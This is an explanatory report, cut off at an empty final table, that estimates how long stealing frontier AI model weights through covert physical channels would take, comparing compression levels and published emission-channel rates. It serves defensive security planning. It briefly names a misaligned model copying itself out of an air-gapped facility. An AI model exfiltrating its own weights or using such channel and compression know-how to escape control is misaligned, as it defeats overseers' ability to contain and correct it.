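# How long it would take to steal frontier model weights through covert physical channels

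## Covert physical channels and the formula for transfer time

A covert physical channel sends data through a physical emission that was not designed to carry it. Every working computer gives off radio waves, light, sound and heat, and its power draw varies with its load. Software that controls one of these can encode data in it, and a receiver within range can decode the data. Such channels tend to be slow, and the files that hold an advanced AI model are very large. Whether a thief could steal a model this way therefore depends mostly on the transfer time, which is the number of bits to move divided by the number of bits per second that get through.

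The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine what it can do. RAND (2024), the US policy research institute, focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about making a model, including computing power, training data and algorithmic work. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be worked out from them.

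### The air gap and what crosses it

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer or network and the outside world. People usually move data across it by hand, on USB drives or other removable media.

RAND defines the highest of its five security levels, Security Level 5 (SL5), as plausibly enough to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL5, weights outside production use are kept on a completely isolated, or air-gapped, network. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the air gap and adds shielding against emissions. Without an internet connection to exploit, a thief would have to carry a storage device out of the building or send the data across the air gap as a physical signal.

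Three kinds of leak are easy to confuse here, and the arithmetic of transfer time suits only one of them.

A network that is air-gapped on paper can still leak data through equipment built to carry it, such as a misconfigured firewall or a laptop plugged in to fix an urgent fault. One expert told RAND that classified networks that test themselves for contact with the internet find unintended communication about 300 times a year. Such leaks run at network speed, so an estimate of transfer time over a covert physical channel is meaningful only if the air gap actually holds.

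In a side channel, the attacker observes signals that the target leaks unintentionally. One of RAND's examples is the CIA's use of microphones in an office below the embassy to pick up sounds from an Egyptian cipher machine. The CIA could not control what the machine emitted, so it had to infer what it could from those sounds.

A covert channel has a cooperating sender. Software on the isolated machine selects the bits, orders them and repeats any that might be lost. This cooperation is why the transfer can be described by a bit rate and a file size, as with a modem.

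Published work does not always distinguish covert channels from side channels. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "side channel" for deliberate signalling as well. RAND treats the two separately and reports that many consider a direct leak of the full weights through side channels infeasible, because the weights are so large and the throughput so low. The same reasoning applies to covert channels, but both weight size and throughput can change. RAND also says that its experts disagreed about side-channel attacks more than about most other threats.

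RAND adds that a side channel can still do damage by leaking a key that unlocks the weights. A key is much smaller than the weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes to send, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 17,700 years. A channel that is too slow to steal weights can therefore still be fast enough to steal secrets.

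### The assumed attacker

Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, splits an attack on an air-gapped network into three phases: getting malicious software in, collecting the data, and getting the data out. Covert channels are used in the third phase. Guri describes emissions travelling to a nearby receiver, such as a smartphone a few metres away, which forwards the data to an attacker who may be anywhere.

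All the estimates below assume that the attacker has completed the first two phases, so the attacker already runs code on the isolated servers, can read the weights there, and has a receiver within range. By default, the estimates are for a stock-hardware channel, which uses only components already in the server. An added-hardware channel is a different and more demanding operation because it requires placing a transmitter or a modified chip in the facility.

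Assuming that the attacker can get malicious code in is not very generous. Guri cites a count by the security company ESET of more than 17 malicious software frameworks aimed at air-gapped networks, and the worm Agent.btz got into classified US military networks on USB drives. The code could also come from a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues count as a form of insider threat. Assuming that the code can read the weights is more generous. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) that decrypt weights only inside the chip and run only signed code. In a facility that met this standard, an intruder on the host computer would find the weights encrypted.

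The assumption makes the calculated time shorter than the whole operation would take, because it excludes months of preparation. For a defender, underestimating the time is safer than overestimating it.

MIRI's post considers a future AI treaty under which a state owns the data center and inspectors watch for hidden communication. The state can build whatever it likes into its own servers, but it loses if the inspectors catch it once. A weight thief does not own the building and has a far harder time installing equipment. The physics and arithmetic apply to both cases. The post's view that defenders hold the advantage rests on inspections and the consequences of being caught, so it does not automatically apply to weight theft.

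### Bit rate, noise and capacity

The bit rate of a channel is the number of bits it delivers per second. Many sources call this "bandwidth", but radio engineers use that word for the width, in hertz (cycles per second), of a frequency band, which is the range of frequencies a signal occupies. MIRI's post uses "bandwidth" in both senses, so anyone who takes numbers from it should check whether the unit is bits per second or hertz.

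Every receiver also picks up noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually quote it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale:

SNR in dB = 10 × log10(signal power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong. At 20 dB the signal is a hundred times stronger, and at −20 dB it is a hundred times weaker.

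Noise makes the receiver misread some bits, and the fraction it misreads is the bit error rate. Weights full of random errors may be of little use, so the sender adds redundant bits that let the receiver detect and repair the errors. If errors fall at random on 1% of bits, the theoretical minimum redundancy is 8% of everything sent. At a 10% error rate, it is 47%. Practical codes need somewhat more. A channel with a high error rate therefore transfers weights much more slowly than its raw bit rate suggests.

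The Shannon–Hartley theorem ties these quantities together. It gives the channel capacity, C, which is the highest bit rate at which anyone can send data reliably over a given band in the presence of noise:

C = B × log2(1 + SNR)

B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is a plain ratio, not a value in decibels. B limits how many separate pulses the channel can carry per second. SNR limits how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm converts that number into bits. This form of the formula applies when signal and noise are spread evenly over the band. Otherwise, the capacity is the sum of the formula's results for narrow slices of the band.

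A band 10 kHz wide, an example MIRI uses, has a capacity of 10,000 bits per second at 0 dB, where the SNR is 1 and log2(2) is 1. At 20 dB the SNR is 100, log2(101) is about 6.66, and the capacity is 66,582 bits per second, so a hundred times more signal power gives less than seven times the data rate. Reducing the power a hundredfold from 0 dB has a much larger effect. At −20 dB the capacity is only about 144 bits per second, though a signal this far below the noise can still carry data slowly.

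Capacity is an upper limit, and as the MIRI post notes, real devices never quite reach it. The calculated limit is only as accurate as the values used for B and the SNR. Assuming a narrower band or a weaker signal than the attacker really has gives a falsely reassuring result. Measured bit rates from published tests, where available, are better for estimating what attackers can do now. Capacity is more useful for working out what they could never do, however good their equipment.

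### The working formula

Transfer time is the payload divided by the bit rate that the channel achieves in practice. The payload is the number of bits that must actually leave the building. Written out:

transfer time = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (bit rate × share of time the channel runs × share of bits that carry payload)

The parameters are the individual weights, and bits per parameter is the storage each one takes in the copy the thief sends. The two shares are numbers between 0 and 1. The first accounts for the hours when nothing gets through because the server is restarting, the malware has lost access or the receiver is absent. A receiver that is present only for a 40-hour working week limits this share to about 0.24. The second accounts for the redundancy described above and the bits used to keep the sender and receiver synchronized.

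Most mistakes with this formula are unit errors. Storage is measured in bytes and transmission in bits, and a byte is 8 bits, so confusing the two throws the answer off by a factor of eight. One terabyte (TB) is 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A kilobit per second is 1,000 bits per second, and a 365-day year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Some software reports file sizes in tebibytes, which are about 10% larger than terabytes, but that difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

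According to a MIRI post, the raw weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, would take over three years to move at 5 kilobits per second. The weights total 70 × 10^9 × 8 = 5.6 × 10^11 bits, or 70 gigabytes. Dividing by 5,000 bits per second gives 1.12 × 10^8 seconds, or 1,296 days (about 3.5 years). An ordinary office network link, at a gigabit per second, would carry the same file in under ten minutes.

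The calculation sets both shares to 1, which assumes that the channel runs continuously and wastes no bits. The right-hand column below uses less favorable values, chosen only for illustration.

| Input | MIRI's figure | With losses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Bits per parameter | 8 | 8 |
| Payload | 5.6 × 10^11 bits | 5.6 × 10^11 bits |
| Bit rate | 5,000 bits/s | 5,000 bits/s |
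| Share of time the channel runs | 1 | 0.24 |
| Share of bits that carry payload | 1 | 0.8 |
| Transfer time | about 3.5 years | about 18.5 years |

The 5 kilobits per second is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. MIRI's post argues that inspectors could tolerate leakage of a few kilobits per second and save a great deal on defences, and it uses the 70-billion-parameter example to show how little an adversary could do with such a slow channel. Some other channels are much faster, and the largest models have far more than 70 billion parameters.

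Noise changes the transfer time more than either share does. If a sender could reach full capacity on the 10 kHz band from before, the 70-billion-parameter model would take 97 days to transfer at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, 1.8 years at 0 dB and about 124 years at −20 dB.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the bit rate a channel would have to sustain, which is often the quicker way to check someone else's claim. The required rate is the payload divided by the longest time the thief could take. Moving 5.6 × 10^11 bits in one year requires about 17.8 kilobits per second, running continuously with no losses. Moving them in 30 days requires about 216 kilobits per second.

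## How many bits a frontier model's weights contain

As of 2026, the largest published models have one to three trillion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the worked example. At the same 8 bits per parameter, a thief would have to move 14 to 40 times as much data to copy one of them. Some developers now store weights at fewer than 8 bits, though, and a thief can shrink the file further before sending it.

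### Parameter counts

Laboratories that sell access to their models but keep the weights private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rarely publish parameter counts. Open-weight models are the nearest substitute, because anyone can download the files and count the parameters.

The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It has one trillion parameters, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion by Mistral's own count. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro and 285 billion for the smaller V4 Flash. The largest of the group is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

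Parameter counts for the same model can differ slightly. For the August 2026 release of V4 Pro, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists 1.65 trillion parameters, including an add-on module for generating text faster. 6block's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF*, which repackages the release in smaller formats, lists 1.57 trillion. This 5% difference makes no practical difference to an estimate of transfer time.

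All of these are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each token uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers therefore list a "total" parameter count and an "activated" count, which determines how much computing the model needs to produce a token. The payload depends on the total count, because different tokens go to different experts and a thief needs all of them. Using Kimi K3's activated count in the formula gives a transfer time 27 times too short.

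A training checkpoint, the set of files from which a developer can resume training, can be several times larger than the weights because it also holds the running state of the training algorithm. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need that state, so using the checkpoint's size would overestimate how much data they have to steal.

How far closed models differ from these is uncertain. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters for a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. In Moonshot AI's own benchmark results, Kimi K3 scored close to closed models of mid-2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.5, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Closed models therefore probably don't need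 to be vastly larger to perform as they do, but the scores are weak evidence about size, since models of very different sizes can score alike. Sizes also change quickly. Moonshot AI's previous generation had one trillion parameters, a little over a third of Kimi K3's.

One trillion parameters is therefore a convenient unit, not an estimate of any particular closed model's size. Developers have released open models 3.5 times smaller and 2.8 times larger, and no public information rules out a closed model with ten trillion parameters.

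The small end of that range deserves more of a defender's attention. DeepSeek's model card, as copied in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, describes V4 Flash as comparable to Pro in reasoning when Flash has more time to think, and only slightly behind on factual knowledge and the most complex tasks. Flash is less than a fifth of Pro's size. If a laboratory keeps both a flagship and a small model like Flash, a thief using a slow channel would probably target the small one.

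### From parameters to bytes

Developers store weights in a few standard number formats, most of which use 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight. One trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits, or 2 TB, at 16 bits each. They take up 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits.

| Model | Total parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion | 570 GB | 285 GB | 143 GB |
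| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1.35 TB | 675 GB | 338 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 800 GB |
| GPT-4 (size assumed by Brown and colleagues) | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 TB | 1.8 TB | 900 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

For the newest open models, the right-hand column is the most realistic. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, using quantization-aware training, in which the model learns to work despite the rounding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the same approach for the earlier trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek released the V4 base models, which have not had their final training as assistants, mostly at 8 bits. The finished V4 models store the experts at 4 bits and most other parameters at 8.

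Mistral offered Mistral Large 3 in both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. *Mistral Large 3*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends the 4-bit version because it performs similarly. It also warns that performance drops on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens and slightly on image tasks. Storing weights in 4 bits thus causes a small loss in performance, at least when the developer converts them after training.

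Actual files are somewhat larger than the table suggests. In the 4-bit format that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use, each block of weights shares a scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. 6block's unshrunk copy of V4 Pro takes up 812.7 gibibytes (about 873 GB), compared with 800 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight. Users in the Hugging Face discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* put that model's total at 1.54 TB, compared with 1.4 TB in the table. The 500 GB figure for one trillion parameters is therefore about 10% low, so estimates based on it understate how long a theft would take, which is the safer error for a defender.

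One participant in the same discussion wrongly insisted that the Kimi K3 files hold 16-bit weights that users could still shrink fourfold. The files total 1.54 TB, or about 4.4 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter they would total 5.6 TB, so they are already compressed roughly fourfold.

Any claim about compression should be checked against the precision of the released weights, because "16-fold compression" usually means 16-fold from a 16-bit original. If the release is 4-bit, the same final file is a fourfold reduction. Storing a 4-bit model at higher precision does not restore the information that the first rounding removed. 6block calculated that an 8-bit version of V4 Pro would be 96% larger than the original release and no better.

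A closed laboratory may still keep 16-bit copies of its weights, for example while a model is in training, but a thief could reduce their precision before sending them. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a conversion of an earlier Kimi model from 16 bits to 4, takes up about 75% less disk space than the original, as expected. The precision at which a laboratory stores its weights therefore sets only an upper limit on the payload.

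### What lossless compression saves

Lossless compression, the kind a zip file uses, shortens a file without changing its contents. It can only remove what is predictable. BF16, a common 16-bit format for large models, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough magnitude) and seven for the finer digits. The sign and the finer digits look nearly random, so they compress poorly. The exponent is more predictable because most weights in a layer have similar magnitudes.

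If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve, each weight's exponent takes up 8 bits but carries only about 2.5 bits of information. An ideal compressor would then need about 10.5 bits per weight instead of 16, which would shrink a 2 TB file to about 1.3 TB. The saving for a real file will depend on how closely its weights follow a bell curve.

Lossless compression saves less once a developer has quantized the weights. For 8-bit numbers with four exponent bits, the same calculation gives a saving of just under a fifth. A 4-bit number in the format of Kimi K3 can take only 15 different values, and rounding spreads the weights fairly evenly over them, so compression saves a few percent at most. The one-third saving on 16-bit weights therefore does not apply to a 500 GB quantized file. Lossless compression also shrinks the weights much less than quantization does, and a compressed 16-bit file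 is still larger than an uncompressed 8-bit one.

### How far quantization goes without repair

Below 4 bits per weight, every further reduction in size reduces accuracy. People who want to run these models on smaller machines have measured the loss on models of frontier size.

6block made a series of smaller versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro and measured the perplexity of each. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

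| Bits per parameter | File size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.88 | 764 GB | 1.62 |
| 3.15 | 620 GB | 1.67 |
| 2.99 | 587 GB | 1.76 |
| 1.89 | 372 GB | 3.70 |
| 1.72 | 337 GB | 4.11 |

Going from 3.88 bits to 2.99 raises perplexity by only 0.14. Going from 2.99 to 1.89 more than doubles perplexity. 6block also built two versions between those sizes but withdrew them because they were worse than smaller files. One had a perplexity of 21.7, though its size and contents looked normal. 6block suspects that its method for storing experts at about 2 bits works poorly on models of this design.

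The test behind these numbers covers only about 6,000 tokens of English text, and 6block ran no benchmarks of reasoning or coding. The smallest versions might fail to follow instructions in ways that perplexity does not measure. Still, the drop occurs at a bit width consistent with what others attempt. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which is meant to fit Kimi K3 on a single server with eight accelerators, stores the experts at 2.5 bits. For a model that has to work as soon as it arrives, the practical minimum in 2026 looks like 2.5 to 3 bits per parameter, or 310 to 375 GB per trillion parameters.

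### Compression that the thief repairs afterwards

Compressed weights used to serve a model must work as they are, and quickly, for every request. A thief needs the file to be small only during the transfer, and may have weeks or months afterwards to restore it. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a file can get under this looser requirement by compressing models further than anyone would for serving, then repairing them with more training on ordinary text.

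The main experiments used two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects on which random guessing gets about 25%, and log loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on a collection of web text. The comparison method was AQLM, an advanced quantization method designed for serving models.

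| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU after repair | Log loss after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 3.22 | 34.0 |

Readers who go back to the paper should know that its row labels run against intuition: "low compression" there marks the smallest file.

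The result for Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits is the strongest. The model lost 1.6 points on MMLU, while the AQLM version of the same size did no better than guessing. The repair used one billion tokens, about 0.01% of Qwen2's training data. When Brown and colleagues gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6, about chance, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed file and not from the repair.

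This is about 14-fold compression (16 bits divided by 1.15), not 16-fold as Brown and colleagues describe it. They also describe it as causing no loss of performance, but the log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means that the probability the model typically gave to the right next token fell by about a third. A multiple-choice exam can miss this kind of damage.

Qwen2-7B did much worse. At 1.52 bits, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, losing about half of its margin over guessing. At 3 bits, the new method had no advantage over AQLM. One likely reason is that the larger model got far less repair training, with 50 million tokens instead of one billion, or about 90 times less per parameter. The experiment cannot show whether 7B models are harder to compress this way or whether Brown and colleagues stopped the repair too early.

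Some considerations favor the thief. A state that stole a frontier model could spend much more on repairing it than an academic group could. Brown and colleagues also found that among the Pythia models, which are open and differ mainly in size, the larger ones lost less precision at the same number of bits.

Other considerations point the opposite way. Both Qwen2 models are dense, so they use every parameter on every token. Open frontier models are mixtures of experts, and in Kimi K3 an average expert would process under 2% of the repair text, so repair might need far more text. If the amount needed grows in proportion to parameters, scaling up from Qwen2-1.5B gives about 670 billion tokens for a trillion-parameter model, roughly a tenth as many as Qwen2-1.5B was originally trained on. It is also unclear how the method would affect weights that the developer has already rounded to 4 bits.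 The abilities that make a frontier model worth stealing, such as long stretches of autonomous coding, are also harder to preserve than exam scores. Storing Mistral Large 3 in 4 bits already made it worse on long inputs.

The paper's most striking figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The figure is based only on weight error, the average squared difference between the original and restored weights. Brown and colleagues did not repair or test a Llama model compressed that far, and they say they lacked the resources for full evaluations.

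There is a reason to be doubtful about it. For independent weights that follow a bell curve with variance σ², information theory gives the smallest possible average squared error D at R bits per weight:

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

The error is at least 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits, about 20% at 1.15 bits, and 87% at 0.1 bits, where almost nothing of the original would survive. The weights of a real model are not independent, so a compressor can exploit patterns among them, but bringing the error near zero at 0.1 bits would require an enormous amount of structure. Another possible explanation is that the weights of Llama-3-70B are smaller numbers than those of Llama-3-8B, which would make the squared error small in absolute terms even if the relative damage was large. Settling the question would require repairing the model and testing it.

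In their abstract, Brown and colleagues claim 16- to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. The lower end roughly matches the test on Qwen2-1.5B. The upper end would mean 0.16 bits per parameter, far below the smallest size in the Qwen2 tests. They assumed 32-fold compression, or 0.5 bits per parameter, when calculating attack times and the resulting detection odds. That is slightly below the 0.58 bits at which Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points.

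Developers can do little to make the weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty on regularities between its weights, it became only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

### Five payloads for one trillion parameters

The estimates from here on use five payloads, all for a model with one trillion parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Payload | In bits | What supports it |
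|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 1.6 × 10^13 | An unquantized copy |
| 8 | 1 TB | 8 × 10^12 | Mistral Large 3 and the DeepSeek V4 base models use this precision |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 × 10^12 | Kimi K3 and most of DeepSeek V4 Pro use this precision |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.15 × 10^12 | One successful test, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with repair afterwards |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 1 × 10^11 | Speculative: weight error only, no tested model |

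The best central case is 500 GB, since developers already ship models at that size and a thief could run the model immediately. A defender who wants a margin should plan for 144 GB, although no one has shown that a model anywhere near this large works at that size. The 12.5 GB figure is useful for testing whether a conclusion would survive a breakthrough in compression. No experiment supports a forecast that relies on it, but a plan that depends on it being impossible is fragile.

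The size of any other model's weights is the figure for a one-trillion-parameter model times its own parameter count in trillions. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, comes to 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter, about 400 GB at 1.15 bits and 35 GB at 0.1 bits.

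## Demonstrated channel rates and the transfer times they give

To move the 500 GB payload in one year, a channel has to carry about 127 kilobits per second continuously. Most covert channels that researchers have demonstrated on ordinary computers carry 1 kilobit per second or less, under a hundredth of that rate. One demonstrated channel, BitJabber, has reached 300 kilobits per second with the receiving antenna right beside the computer. How much a defender should worry about this rate, or any rate below, depends on the test conditions.

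### How to read a published rate

Researchers tend to report their highest rate and longest distance together, but the two often come from different tests. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent data from a video cable and reported "a maximum distance of 87.5m or a rate of 21.6 kbps". They measured 21.6 kilobits per second at 10 m. At 87.5 m, outdoors, they used a setting that carries at most 1.16 kilobits per second. Their table comparing channels lists a distance of up to 132 m, which they reached with a third setting that carries 180 bits per second.

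A table in *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) has the same problem. One row lists BitJabber at 300,000 bits per second, 0.1% errors and 6 m, but their measurement at 6 m was at 1,000 bits per second. Sending 500 GB over 6 m would take 154 days at the listed rate and 127 years at the measured one.

A channel's bit rate also means little without its error rate, which varies from machine to machine. GSMem, a 2015 channel that uses radio emissions from computer memory, had an error rate of 0.087% at 1,000 bits per second in its inventors' tests. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt it on three desktop computers and measured error rates from 0 to 4.67% at the same bit rate. With a wall between the computer and the receiver, the error rate on one machine was 38%, which leaves the channel nearly useless.

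The rate also depends on the receiver. Some channels need only a phone. The faster radio channels usually need a software-defined radio (a general-purpose receiver with computer-controlled tuning and decoding) and often a directional antenna. A rate measured with that equipment doesn't show what a phone could pick up.

Of the test conditions, duration matters most for weights. Researchers build these channels to leak passwords, keys and short documents, so their tests tend to be short. Sun and colleagues calculated that their largest message, 100 kilobits, would take 4.6 seconds to send at their fastest setting. A 500 GB file is 40 million times larger. A test that lasts seconds cannot show whether a channel would keep the same rate for five months.

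Secondary sources add errors. Zhan and colleagues warn that they estimated some distances and error rates in their table from other researchers' descriptions. They put the range of the EMLoRa channel at 250 m, while Sun and colleagues put it at 40 to 137 m. One passage of *TEMPEST-LoRa* gives the top rate as 21.6 bits per second, which is a thousand times too low.

### Heat and sound

Heat is the slowest carrier, because a computer takes minutes to warm up and cool down. In BitWhisper (2015), one computer's processor warms the temperature sensors of another computer up to 40 cm away. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists BitWhisper's rate as 1 to 8 bits per hour. At 8 bits per hour, sending 500 GB would take about 57 million years.

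Sound is faster. Fansmitter (2016) uses cooling-fan noise to carry 0.25 bits per second over up to 8 m. Hard-drive noise has reached 3 bits per second, and power-supply noise has reached 50. In 2014, an ultrasonic channel using computer loudspeakers carried 230 bits per second over up to 11 m, with 2% errors. Even at that rate, transferring 500 GB would take 551 years. Servers in racks rarely have loudspeakers, though, so their relevant sound sources are fans, drives and power supplies.

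### Magnetic fields

Low-frequency magnetic fields carry data slowly and weaken very quickly with distance, but they pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. *ODINI* (2018) compares this to a compass still working inside one.

The tests in *MAGNETO* (2018), in which a phone picked up the magnetic field of a computer's processor, show how quickly:

| Rate | Errors at 1 cm | At 5 cm | At 10 cm | At 15 cm |
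|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits/s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 1 bit/s | 0% | 0% | 20% | over 30% |
| 5 bits/s | 0% | 20% | 30% | over 30% |

The researchers concluded that the channel suits only small secrets such as keys and passwords.

ODINI uses a better magnetic sensor and is often quoted at 40 bits per second at 1.5 m through a Faraday cage. But the error tests in *ODINI* ran only to 1.2 m, and Zhan and colleagues put the channel's error rate at 30%. At that error rate, 40 raw bits per second deliver at most about 5 useful bits per second.

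*ODINI* also contains one of the few published capacity calculations for a covert channel. For a sensor with a bandwidth of 50 Hz, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives desktop and server computers a limit of 300 bits per second close up and 30 at 1.5 m. These limits imply that the signal power is about 60 times the noise power close up and about half the noise power at 1.5 m. No coding scheme could therefore make a rate of 40 bits per second reliable at 1.5 m with that sensor.

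The newest magnetic channel, MagWhisper, uses the magnetic field around the power line of a graphics processor (GPU), the most important component in an AI data center. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) tested it on three consumer cards, the GTX 1080 Ti, RTX 2070 and RTX 3060 Ti, and reached 133 bits per second with under 1.2% errors, at up to 35 cm. It worked through a wall and from inside a Faraday cage. The same GPU activity also changes the card's radio emissions, which they received at 14 m with a directional antenna, at the same rate and with under 0.7% errors. Shielding can block the radio version. Magnetic channels that use GPUs are several times faster than those that use CPUs, but at 133 bits per second, 500 GB would still take about 950 years.

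### Power draw

A sensor on the wiring can follow changes in a computer's power draw. Guri's group introduced this approach in *PowerHammer* (2018). It reached 1,000 bits per second with the sensor on the line that feeds the computer's outlet, and 10 bits per second with the sensor at the building's main electrical panel, where the loads of many devices mix.

*Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of how GPU workloads can disturb power systems, sent data by varying a GPU's load. Each bit lasted 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 bits per second before allowing for errors.

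Choi and colleagues published the most recent channel of this kind in October 2026. It switches a USB port's power management, and the receiver is a charging phone or someone who can see a connected device. It carried 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second with phones and up to 1 bit per second with a mouse. The researchers propose it only for short secrets. New channels keep appearing, but many use a new route without achieving a higher rate.

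### Light

Indicator lights can switch quickly, and a receiver with optical equipment can read them from far away. The fastest single light in the table by Zhan and colleagues is a hard drive's activity light, which carried 4,000 bits per second over distances of up to 20 m in a 2017 test. A keyboard light carried 450 bits per second. Guri's group also sent data through the status lights of routers in *xLED* (2017), and data centers are full of network equipment.

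All these channels require a clear line of sight, so they don't work from a windowless room unless the receiver is inside it. At 4,000 bits per second, one light would take almost 32 years to send 500 GB. One camera could record many lights at once, which would raise the total rate.

### Radio emissions

Radio waves pass through most walls, and nearly all the faster channels use them. The older ones have the following rates:

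- AirHopper (2014) uses a video cable and a phone's FM receiver and carries 100 to 480 bits per second over 7 to 22 m.
- USBee (2016) uses the USB data lines and carries 160 to 640 bits per second over about 1 m.
- GSMem (2015) uses memory and carries 100 to 1,000 bits per second over 1 to 5.5 m.

*COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) sends data through the emissions of a computer's power supply, at up to 1,000 bits per second over a range of 2 m or a little more. The receiver is a phone or laptop with an antenna that costs about a dollar. Unlike many other channels, the channel also works from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware.

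In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) also used memory to transmit data, testing three desktop computers with a software-defined radio. The signal reached 3 m at 1,000 bits per second with 2 to 4% errors, 4.5 m at 200 bits per second with 3 to 4% errors, and 7 m at 100 bits per second with no errors. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 38 dB at 0.5 m to 8 dB at 7 m. BitJabber, published four years earlier, uses the same component and runs up to 300 times faster, so an estimate based on the latest paper would greatly overstate the time needed to steal the weights.

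Increasing a covert channel's range lowers its rate. In *When LoRa Meets EMR*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) decoded signals from the memory of laptops, desktops and servers from hundreds of metres away, and through shielding that experts had considered sufficient. Their channel, EMLoRa, carries at most 14 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take under 20 seconds, but 500 GB would take about 9,000 years.

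TEMPEST-LoRa comes closest to having both. In its main version, the receiver is an ordinary gateway for LoRa, a radio standard for low-power sensors. With an HDMI video cable as the source, Sun and colleagues measured 21.6 kilobits per second at 10 m and 21.0 at 40 m, the far end of their test office. These rates exclude packets that arrived with errors. All the cables they tried worked, including shielded ones from several manufacturers. The fastest setting handled packets of up to 360 bits without loss but failed completely at 400, so it can send a large file only as a great many small packets.

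At 21 kilobits per second, 500 GB takes six years and 144 GB takes about 21 months. The channel also needs a video cable carrying a signal. Racked servers mostly run without monitors, so the likelier source is a workstation on the isolated network, which would need access to the weights.

The table compares these channels, except BitJabber. The times assume the top rate, no errors and no interruptions. For several of the older channels, the distance is the longest reported and may not have been reached at the top rate.

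| Channel | Year | Emitting part | Top rate (bits/s) | Distance | Time for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
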